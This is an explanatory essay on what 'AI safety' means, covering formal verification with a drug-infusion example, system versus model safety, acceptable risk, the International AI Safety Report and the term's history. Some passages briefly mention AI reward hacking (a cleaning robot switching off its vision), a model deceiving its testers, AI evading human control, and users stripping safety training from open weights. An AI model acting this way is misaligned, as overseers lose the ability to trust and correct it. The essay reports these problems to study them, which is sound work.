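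Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it fails to. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not use "safety" in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense, and their specifications can include probabilities and hyperproperties.

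For example, suppose a drug flows steadily into a patient's vein. Its concentration in her blood settles at roughly the infusion rate divided by her clearance, the volume of blood her body clears of the drug each hour. This formula is the world model. The specification is that the concentration must never exceed 20 mg per litre, and the hospital knows only that her clearance is between 4 and 6 litres an hour.

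If the AI system proposes 100 mg an hour, the level could reach 100 ÷ 4 = 25 mg per litre, so the verifier rejects the proposal. At 80 mg an hour, the level cannot exceed 20 mg per litre, so the verifier approves it. The verifier does not need the patient's exact clearance or any information about how the AI system arrived at its proposal.

The same method can deal with people whose behaviour is hard to predict. The world model could include the possibilities that the doctor accepts the recommendation, halves it or ignores it, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier would have to show that the patient is safe in every case. This is cautious, but it doesn't require an accurate model of the doctor's mind.

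A proof can be very difficult to find but is much easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People could therefore let a powerful AI system search for proofs without trusting it. They would still have to trust the world model and the specification, since a proof shows only that the specification holds in the world model.

Errors in the world model also add up. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the guaranteed probability of safety for a 1,000-step plan is only about 37%. They therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a simpler backup ready to take over.

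### Can anyone specify harm?

The most serious objection to the proposal is that nobody can write a complete specification of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm.

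A substitute for a safety property that is easier to measure may fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the hospital treats a recommendation as harmless if the patient makes no complaint within 30 days. A system optimised to minimise these complaints might end up recommending drugs whose side effects appear after 40 days.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that many useful tasks do not require a definition of harm. For example, a machine that makes DNA could come with a proof that it cannot produce any pathogen on a given list. They also argue that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. One can state formally that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can state formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every possible image.

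Another option is to specify a property stricter than safety. The hospital could allow only doses that are safe for the weakest patient on the ward. It would then not have to decide exactly where harm begins, but some patients would get too little of the drug. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI systems to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two proposed versions give different results so that people can choose between them.

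Finally, they reply that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because they also have to formalise what the system should aim for. This is true, but a doctor who tests the assistant, unlike a verifier, can recognise a harm that nobody had thought to write down. A gap in the specification is also more dangerous when the product comes with a proof, because people may stop looking for problems.

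The answers are convincing for narrow tasks such as the infusion but much less so for general advice. Dalrymple and colleagues include a medical diagnosis system among their examples and ask it to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. A verifier could not yet check this description of a good doctor. Still, even an incomplete written specification has an advantage over the judgement of a private team of testers, because regulators and patients can read it and object to what it leaves out.

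Researchers have continued to develop some of the mathematics that such guarantees need. Finkbeiner's survey describes new formal languages for hyperproperties and algorithms for checking them, including some that monitor a system as it runs. For chains, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves bounds that let an engineer combine guarantees for single steps into one for the whole sequence.

Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and industrial robots, already has something close to the three-part design. A predictive safety filter uses a model of a machine to check whether the AI system's next action could lead to a forbidden state, and replaces the action if so. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that such filters protect some AI systems but that the methods do not carry over to AI in general.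 Vocabulary is also an obstacle, because "stability" in control engineering describes how a system behaves over time, while recent work on machine learning uses it for performance that holds up when the data change.

This kind of filter would suit an infusion pump, which has one setting and a fairly well understood effect on the patient. But the hospital assistant can write anything, and the effect of what it writes depends on how a doctor interprets it.

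## Is safety a property of the model or of the system in use?

A formal safety property is a condition on what a program does. Safety engineers, who work on aircraft, power stations and medical devices, define safety by what happens to people when someone uses the machine. By their definition, we can't tell whether the language model inside the hospital's assistant is safe without knowing how the hospital uses it. But AI developers routinely test a model for safety before anyone has built a product on it.

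### Acceptable risk

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The definition allows acceptable risk because hardly any complex technology is free of risk. Habli, who adapted the definition for AI, credits it to William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, uses the same definition and counts damage to people's health, to property or to the environment as harm. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli use a baseline from safety science to argue that the word's meaning has since widened.

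Engineers can estimate a risk, but they cannot measure whether it is acceptable. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working alone, seriously harm 20 patients a year through wrong doses, and 2 of the 20 have kidney disease. With the assistant, the total falls to 10 patients, but 8 of the 10 have kidney disease. The assistant is safe by one of the tests that Einarsson and colleagues list, because it does less harm than what it replaces. A kidney patient could reasonably disagree, because the risk to kidney patients has quadrupled.

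Habli therefore asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. Someone needs the authority to decide, and Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take part. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) similarly argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe, and that developers have to deliberate with those affected. Even the proof for the infusion pump assumed a limit of 20 mg per litre, which someone had to choose.

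For the most capable AI models, the developer usually makes this judgement itself. Meta's framework, for example, rules out releasing a model whose risk Meta rates as high. Bengio and colleagues note that such frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling how much risk a developer has accepted on everyone else's behalf.

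The car industry standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers this definition too weak. He compares it to choosing food because it is not poisonous, when people would rather know that it is edible. In his view, a car that meets the definition is merely not dangerous enough to be recalled.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. A safety case for the assistant on an adult ward with a pharmacist on duty would not cover a children's ward at night. The hospital would have to make a new safety case for the children's ward, even though the software was identical.

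### When every part works

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from interactions among a system's parts, including people and procedures as well as machines. A traffic jam is also emergent, since nobody could find it by inspecting one car. In a passage that Dobbe and colleagues quote, Leveson and Joel Moses describe safety as a control problem. Engineers place constraints on how the parts behave and interact, and accidents happen when the constraints are inadequate or nobody enforces them.

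An accident can therefore happen even when no part has failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American health care model that helped decide which high-risk patients got extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much help they needed.

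Two hypothetical patients, Ann and Beth, have equally severe diabetes. Ann, who is white, cost her insurer $8,000 last year, and Beth, who is Black, cost $5,000 because she found it harder to see a doctor. The model correctly predicts the same amounts for next year. Following its rules, the care programme offers a nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $6,000, so Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not.

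The harm came from combining an accurate cost forecast with a programme that used cost as a measure of need, in a country where the relationship between the two differs by race. One could reasonably argue that the specification failed, because someone should have had the model predict illness, but the same model would have worked well for planning an insurer's budget. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed it.

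Engineers can look for such combinations in advance with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They start from the harm and work backwards. If the harm is an overdose, one hazard is that a standard dose reaches a patient with failing kidneys. They list everything that could prevent this, such as the record retrieval, the output filter and the doctor, and ask how each might let the dose through while following its instructions. They might discover that the filter's designer expected the doctor to check kidney function, while the doctor assumed the filter had done so. The hospital could fix that without changing the model, by adding a line on the screen telling the doctor that the filter doesn't check kidney function.

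A component's good record in one system is also weak evidence that it will be safe in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues point out that the MAX-8 version differed in important ways and that Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year.

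### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

A reliable system consistently does what its designers built it to do, under the conditions they planned for. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on Leveson to argue that people who work on AI keep mistaking reliability for safety. Leveson accepts that reliability used to be a good proxy for safety, when most accidents began with a broken part.

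Dobbe's example of a reliable but unsafe system is accurate face recognition used to persecute a minority, which does more harm the more reliably it works. This example depends on a malicious user, though, and Habli would call the result a security event. The health care model is a clearer example, because it forecast costs well and nobody meant any harm.

Dobbe gives AI weather forecasts in aviation as an example of a system that is unreliable but safe. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, which can be expensive, but crews get updated measurements during the flight and have trained for sudden changes in the weather. Because the airline takes these precautions, a wrong forecast rarely endangers a flight, even though the model itself is no more reliable.

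The hospital could do the same. If the assistant got one dose in fifty wrong but a pharmacist independently recalculated every dose, patients might be safer than with a far more accurate assistant that nobody checked. Their safety would depend on the pharmacist continuing to recalculate after months of finding nothing wrong.

### The International AI Safety Report

Dobbe wrote his paper in February 2025 in response to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, published the week before. The Report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and gave dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions as examples. It defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters.

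Dobbe objects that these definitions draw the system too narrowly, leaving out the user, the user's training, the organisation's procedures and the other services the software connects to. A reader who accepts that boundary will look for solutions inside it, such as better filters, and may not consider training staff or banning a particular use. Dobbe grants that the phrase about malfunctions "in high-stakes settings" at least reflects that the setting matters, and that the Report recommended system safety methods. However, the executive summary omits that recommendation.

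The 2026 edition newly defines safety as the property of being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This partly answers Dobbe, an informal reviewer of the edition, because the definition concerns harm and no longer mentions outputs. An assistant could now be considered less safe if a tired doctor misreads its correct answer.

However, the definition of a system has hardly changed and still leaves out the doctor. The new definition of safety also covers only the likelihood of harm, although the same glossary defines risk as likelihood combined with severity. Under this definition, an assistant that often caused mild nausea would count as less safe than one that very rarely killed someone.

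The list of causes is a more serious problem. The glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but Einarsson and colleagues found that harms to society more often come from systems that function correctly. A video feed that keeps teenagers awake at night may be working as the company intended, without anyone misusing it. On a literal reading of the definition, the resulting harm has no bearing on the feed's safety. The definition also fits the Report poorly, because one section covers systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy, that require neither misuse nor malfunction.

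The rest of the 2026 Report takes a wider view of safety than its definition does. Bengio and colleagues want layers of protection that include controls outside the AI model, such as restrictions on the materials for biological weapons. Their glossary explains STPA and ties a safety case to "a given operational context". The Singapore research agenda, also by Bengio and colleagues, lists "system safety assessment" separately from evaluations of AI systems. They therefore seem to accept much of the engineers' argument, even though the Report's definition of safety does not reflect it.

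### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. They start with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open a document, as thousands of honest emails do. This one is malicious because of its attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

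Similarly, a model that refused to state anything false could still help produce disinformation, because a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false posts did.

"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse belong where the attack takes place. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which makes bad intent far easier to recognise than from a single request.

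Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more than their title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should always refuse to make them. A request for intimate images of an adult doesn't establish whether that person consented, so many developers have their models refuse all such requests, which they consider worthwhile even though it blocks some legitimate ones.

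Their remarks on biological weapons have held up less well. In March 2024 they pointed out that the relevant information was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The point about context still holds, since most questions about growing a pathogen look like ordinary biology, but a company that cannot rule out this risk has to act before it sees what its customers build.

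### The case for model-level safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads, speeds and weather in which a driverless car is designed to operate. Upstream work deals with matters that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

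The developer of a general-purpose model does not know the contexts in which it will be used. Thousands of companies may build on the same model, for uses that did not exist when the developer trained it. If the model has picked up a wrong dose from a drug advertisement, every hospital that uses the model has the same error. Each hospital would have to find it separately, whereas the developer can correct it once. Medicines are a partial precedent. A manufacturer tests a drug's toxicity without knowing who will take it, but regulators then approve the drug for stated uses.

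Dobbe would reply that this shows what is wrong with general-purpose models. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests many safety-critical settings should use simpler models that engineers can analyse. A hospital could follow this advice, but it is less helpful for the 700 million or more people who, according to Bengio and colleagues, use leading AI systems every week, mostly in settings no safety engineer has designed.

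When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the developer's filters and monitoring do not come with them, and a user who wants to do harm will not add filters of their own. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, convened by Columbia University and Mozilla, who broadly favour open models. They call safety "as much - if not more" a property of the system than of the model. Yet they also call the safety of the underlying model crucial, and note that most closed models come with some built-in filtering that users of open models have to supply for themselves.

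This argument has a weakness, because users can also remove safety training from published weights, sometimes in minutes. The argument works better for a model's capabilities than for its trained refusals. A developer worried about biological weapons would do better to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, if possible, than to train the model not to share it.

The third reason is that a model brings its capabilities and dispositions to every product that uses it. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, it can do so in any product that gives it enough freedom. A tendency to deceive the people testing it would also carry over, and could do damage before the developer has sold anything. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticizes many policy proposals for failing to confront the realities of creating powerful AI safely. Waiting for a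 stated context of use before assessing a model would be one such failure, since the model could cause harm inside the laboratory.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the counterexample of a program that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever or malevolent the model inside might be, it can only choose between those two labels. The example is sound as long as the restriction holds, but few customers would pay for a general-purpose model and then limit it to two answers. The hospital, for example, bought one because it can write anything.

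Much of the dispute goes away if the two sides distinguish hazard from risk. A dangerous capability is a hazard, and it can be a property of a model. Arsenic is toxic wherever it is, but whether it poses an acceptable risk depends on how it is stored and who can get to it. Developers who measure what a model could help a criminal do are measuring something real, but they are measuring hazards, so they should not call the model safe based on a good result.

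### Both views in the hospital

The two views suggest different remedies for the assistant's problems.

| Problem | What the developer can do to the model | What the hospital can do around it |
|---|---|---|
| A dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys | Correct what the model learned from drug advertising | Check every dose against the latest kidney test |
| An employee uses a patient's record for blackmail | Very little, because the request looks like routine care | Let staff open only their own patients' records |
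| Some groups get worse advice for years | Test the model on records that differ only in ethnicity, and retrain it | Compare the care that each group actually receives |
| Someone asks how to make a toxin | Keep the knowledge out or train the model to refuse | Block requests unrelated to patient care |

The system view explains the blackmail case better, because the patient could suffer even if the model behaved perfectly. It also explains why the dangerous dose required a bad draft, a tired doctor and a filter with a single fixed limit. The model view is more useful for the toxin case. The hospital may need only its own filter, but the developer has to consider everyone else who can use the same model without that filter.

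*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, recommends deciding case by case whether to intervene in the model, the system or the deployment. That is right about remedies, but "safe" in the engineering sense still describes the assistant in use. Testing the model alone can reveal a reason not to use it on a ward, but cannot show that the ward is safe.

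### How much of the surroundings to include

If safety belongs to the system in use, somebody has to decide where that system ends. Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" to include data, models and interfaces, but also procurement, incentives, cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". By that definition, the assistant's system also includes the staff shortage that put the doctor on a double shift, and perhaps the health budget that caused the shortage. Both contributed to the overdose, but a hospital that had to assess its country's health policy before switching on the software would never complete the assessment.

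Cars raise the same difficulty. Brakes and seat belts are clearly part of car safety, but air pollution is harder to classify. Exhaust fumes damage people's health, so they are a harm under IEC 61508's definition, and a car produces them even when everything works. But governments usually regulate fumes separately from crashes, and a car's emissions don't affect its crash-test rating. The boundary has also moved over time. Kroll and colleagues recount that the car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued in 1965 that manufacturers shared the responsibility.

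Systems engineers decide what to include in a system by first defining the harms they want to prevent, then including as much of the surroundings as they need to trace how those harms could come about. If the harm is injury in a crash, the system includes the driver and the road but not the exhaust fumes. If it is any damage to health from driving, the system also includes the fumes and the amount of traffic. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't help with choosing the harms, which takes the same kind of value judgement as deciding what risk is acceptable.

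A workable boundary for the hospital would include everything it can change that affects the chance of an overdose, such as the doctors' rota. The hospital should then state in its safety case what it assumes about everything else, for instance that the developer will give notice before replacing the model. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the hospital can no longer rely on that safety case.

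## How did AI safety widen from technical reliability to social and existential harm?

Engineers wrote safety cases long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli trace the practice to the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. It suited the machines of the time, such as nuclear plants, which had few links to other systems, followed fixed procedures and failed in ways engineers understood. Engineers worried mostly about deaths, burns and broken bones, but they also counted severe psychological harm, such as trauma. They also studied how a crowded cockpit display can overload pilots, because overload slows their reactions.

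Software engineers' safety methods assume that people have explicitly programmed a machine's control structure. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) concludes that these methods cannot make AI safe by themselves. Most of the people who first wrote about "AI safety", however, were worried about human extinction and were not trying to extend the engineers' work.

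### Friendly AI and "safety engineering"

In the 2000s, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the idea of "Friendly AI", his term for a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) that reliably acts on human values. In a 2008 chapter, he argued that an AI system could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the same worry in engineers' terms. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2013), he called for a new science of safety engineering and challenged researchers to build systems capable of "proving that they are in fact safe even under recursive self-improvement", in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. He proposed this as an alternative to machine ethics, which tries to build machines that make moral judgements. MIRI, a research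 institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, interviewed him about the proposal and quoted his view that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding".

Yampolskiy and Fox proposed a rather different plan under the same name in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They wanted AI systems to have "human-friendly values", and thought it misguided to limit a system's harmful effects by constraining its behaviour. Fox worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI.

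Engineers had asked only for acceptable risk in a stated context of use. A proof that a machine will stay safe while it redesigns itself is a much stronger demand, and no such machine existed. The word "accident" could even refer to catastrophe. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in his pessimistic moments rated an accident involving AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer.

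### Accidents in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought the subject much closer to ordinary machine learning. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of AI systems. They noted that in public discussions people often called the work of reducing this risk "AI safety". Their running example was a robot that cleans an office.

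| What goes wrong in the design | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer gives it the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The designer gives it the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking whose things are whose |
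| The objective is right but the robot learns badly | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but the robot learns badly | Distributional shift | Use methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The vase example shows how technical the agenda was. A designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, measuring the difference between the room now and at the start. But this would also penalise the robot when a colleague moved a chair, giving it a reason to stop her. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This is flawed too, because doing nothing can cause harm. A robot that stops moving its arms while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

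None of this requires a superintelligent machine, and Amodei and colleagues thought that invoking one could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They still expected their research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) connects several of the problems with earlier writing on superintelligence. It relates negative side effects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip problem, in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up everything else to make them. It also relates scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a machine cleverer than its supervisors.

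The definition covers more than the paper does. If a hiring program learns to reject women and nobody intended it, that counts as an accident, but Amodei and colleagues list fairness among the "related problems", along with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. In the hospital, the excessive dose would therefore fall within the paper's subject, while the blackmail would come under abuse and the worse advice for some groups under fairness. They supported research on all the related problems but left it to others.

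They also classified accidents by the step in the technical design that went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook everything around the machine. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the five problems to real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

Many readers still associated the field with the distant future. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) described AI safety as focused on "long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), then called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a landmark. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) identified two motives for the field: an old concern about a "technological singularity" and the newer use of machine learning in critical infrastructure.

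*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, suggests that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by widening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The post gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. This is one participant's view, and it doesn't establish what the paper's six researchers intended. They had good reason to choose their problems anyway, since people could run experiments on them. But they did overlap with the people worried about extinction. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, paid for part of Paul Christiano's work on the paper.

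### Long tails and a summit

Two of the six, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also helped write the next influential definition, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper defined safety research in machine learning (ML) as work meant to make people's use of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from unusual or extreme events. Hendrycks and colleagues give the stock market crash of 1987 as an example, so these events don't have to threaten humanity.

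This definition no longer required the harm to be an accident. It also covered "systemic safety", the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. It included research beyond robot design, on using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help institutions make better decisions.

The choice of words was partly tactical. Hendrycks later explained, in a forum post he co-wrote, that the paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post also presented many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk. This is better evidence of deliberate broadening than the recollection about 2015, because it comes from someone who wrote the definition.

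Few people outside the field used the term "AI safety" until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In *AI safety*, Nerlich (2024) searched a database of English-language news and found that coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply soon after the release. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and documents associated with it differed on what AI safety was.

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government said the event would focus on misuse and loss of control, though this was "not to minimise" wider risks to society. A discussion paper it published for the summit added a separate category for societal harms, covering a degraded information environment, labour market disruption and bias. The paper carried a notice that it did not represent government policy. The declaration that governments agreed at the summit also brought in human rights and the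 United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain this history with "concept creep", a term Nick Haslam used in psychology in 2016 for the way words for harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word later spread horizontally to new kinds of case, such as adults at work and abuse online, and vertically to milder cases, including unintentional or one-off acts.

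To show that the meaning of "safety" has widened in the same way, Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition, freedom from unacceptable risk, and count only harm to health, property or the environment. They use it because many authors see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering, and because engineers broadly agree on what the definition means.

Compared with this, safety now extends horizontally to systemic injustice, which affects whole groups or institutions. Examples are lending software that disadvantages one race and fake news convincing enough to undermine trust in elections. Fearnley and Habli claim that safety engineers had considered injustice before, but only as a side issue.

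They count extinction as another horizontal extension, which is harder to accept. Death is the most traditional harm, and extinction is the same harm on the largest scale. They answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create value and meaning, which people could suffer without dying. Those losses are new kinds of harm, but most people who fear extinction also fear dying.

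The vertical spread is to milder psychological harm, such as anxiety or reduced emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is good overall. They think it encourages assessors to look beyond a system's technical parts to the people and institutions that help determine its risks. They also expect safety cases to become clearer, because an author who can't assume that "harm" means injury has to say which harms the case covers and for whom the risk is acceptable. This second benefit seems doubtful, because authors could be just as specific with a narrow definition, and a broad one makes them be specific because readers can no longer infer much from the word "safety".

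The drawbacks they list include quarrels over what the field is for and "safetywashing", Ren and colleagues' term for a company presenting a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. A broad definition makes safetywashing easier, since a model that knows more will often do better on tests of qualities such as truthfulness.

### Did the field really widen?

Haslam followed the meanings of words within psychology, whereas Fearnley and Habli compare what one community means by "safety" with what another means by "AI safety". They acknowledge in a footnote that some of the change comes from this difference in context. Two communities can use a word differently without either having changed its meaning.

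Their explanation also only partly fits the dates. They attribute the expansion directly to advances in AI, such as systems that learn, converse and operate on a huge scale. That explains concerns about chatbots, but Yudkowsky was writing about extinction well before any of the systems they describe existed.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", though their evidence is a single undated statement from MIRI. Other accounts support this view. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces early concern about AI's safety to discussions of superintelligence from the mid-2000s. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reports that for most of the previous decade a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the term, while researchers on bias and surveillance thought they were working in separate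 fields.

So whether AI safety has widened, and in which direction, depends on where the story begins.

| Starting point | Harms covered at the start | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety science | Injury, death, damage to property and the environment | Injustice, loss of human autonomy, milder psychological harm |
| Writing on superintelligence, 2000s | Extinction | Everyday accidents, then bias and other social harms |
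| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Accidents caused by poor design | Misuse, systemic risks, social harms |
| Research on the social effects of algorithms | Discrimination, surveillance, fraud and more | A narrower focus on advanced AI |

The superintelligence row is the best-supported history of the phrase "AI safety". The phrase began with concern about extinction rather than reliability, took in ordinary accidents around 2015 and expanded to social harm mostly after ChatGPT. The safety-science row is a fair account of how the engineers' concept of safety changed when other people applied it to AI.

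The terms people coined along the way fit this order. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says that "alignment" began as a name for the hard technical problem of existential safety, namely how to build an AI system that people can trust not to act against them. "AI existential safety" came into use because "AI safety" had become too diluted. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines it as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least comparable to extinction in moral significance. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* reports that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for existential safety again, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

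### One name or several?

The argument over the term became public in 2023. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote in *Science* that people who control advanced digital technology will, unless restrained, sacrifice "human rights, social justice, and democracy" for power and profit. They concluded that AI safety must include reducing risks to those values. Before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government to adopt an "expansive" definition covering accidents, misuse, structural harm to society or the economy, and "upstream" harm such as poor working conditions among suppliers. Its accidents included both car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms. The 2016 definition would also cover both if read without the paper's list of related problems.

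Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need different names, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also asked people to name the particular danger they had in mind, such as deepfakes. Someone who cares mainly about fair loans could agree to this modest request.

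John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had extended safety beyond catastrophe and threats of death or injury to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argued that no single body could do it all, and that linking bioweapons to disputes about diversity would politicize both.

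The comparison works because other American agencies already deal with discrimination and emissions. Supporters of a broad definition fear that AI will be different. If governments hold summits and set up institutes only for "AI safety", nobody may be responsible for harms outside the definition. Creating other bodies could also address this, but a campaigner may find it easier to change a definition than to found an agency.

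Each side accused the other of changing the meaning of "AI safety". Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson replied that safety work by academics and by companies' trust and safety teams had always been broad, and that the British government was narrowing it. She is right that this work has a long history, but she doesn't show that the people doing it called it "AI safety", and Albergotti reports that they saw themselves as belonging to other fields. Yudkowsky overlooks that people who shared his concern about extinction also broadened the term, including Hendrycks, who has described his own part in it.

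The broad view has since expanded to new harms. A 2025 report by François and colleagues on the meeting of specialists who broadly favour open AI models records a call to look "beyond categories like bias, fairness, and harmful outputs" to climate change, warfare, welfare means-testing and policing. Bias appears here as one of the usual categories, although in 2023 people were still arguing over whether it counted as safety at all.

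Kroll and colleagues (2026) say AI safety "is, and ought to focus on," harms that are happening now and that fall mostly on marginalised communities. This is plainly wrong as a description of the field, much of which concerns future systems, but it is clear enough as a proposal. They are also stricter about method than most who favour a broad scope. For them, safety is engineering work to ensure that a system does not show defined undesired behaviours, and they warn against confusing it with "responsible use" or "risk management". A vague promise to use AI responsibly would therefore not count as safety, even if it was about racial bias.

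### Chatbots and mental health

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, typically had limited potential to cause harm. They were more concerned about machines that directly control things like industrial processes. Companion chatbots only produce words, but they have become the main example of safety's vertical spread. They can play a character and hold conversations that seem deeply personal with the same person every night.

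Fearnley and Habli cite research that links regular chatbot use to distress, over-dependence and addictive behaviour. Some of it is weaker than they suggest. They report that more than 34.4% of participants in a study by Qiu and colleagues got worse after talking to character-based chatbots, but those participants were simulated users. Their source for the claim that over-reliance on chatbots is a risk factor for depression is a newspaper article explaining what ChatGPT is. They also cite Laestadius and colleagues' study of the companion app Replika, which is better evidence that emotional dependence can harm real users, though it doesn't show how common the harm is.

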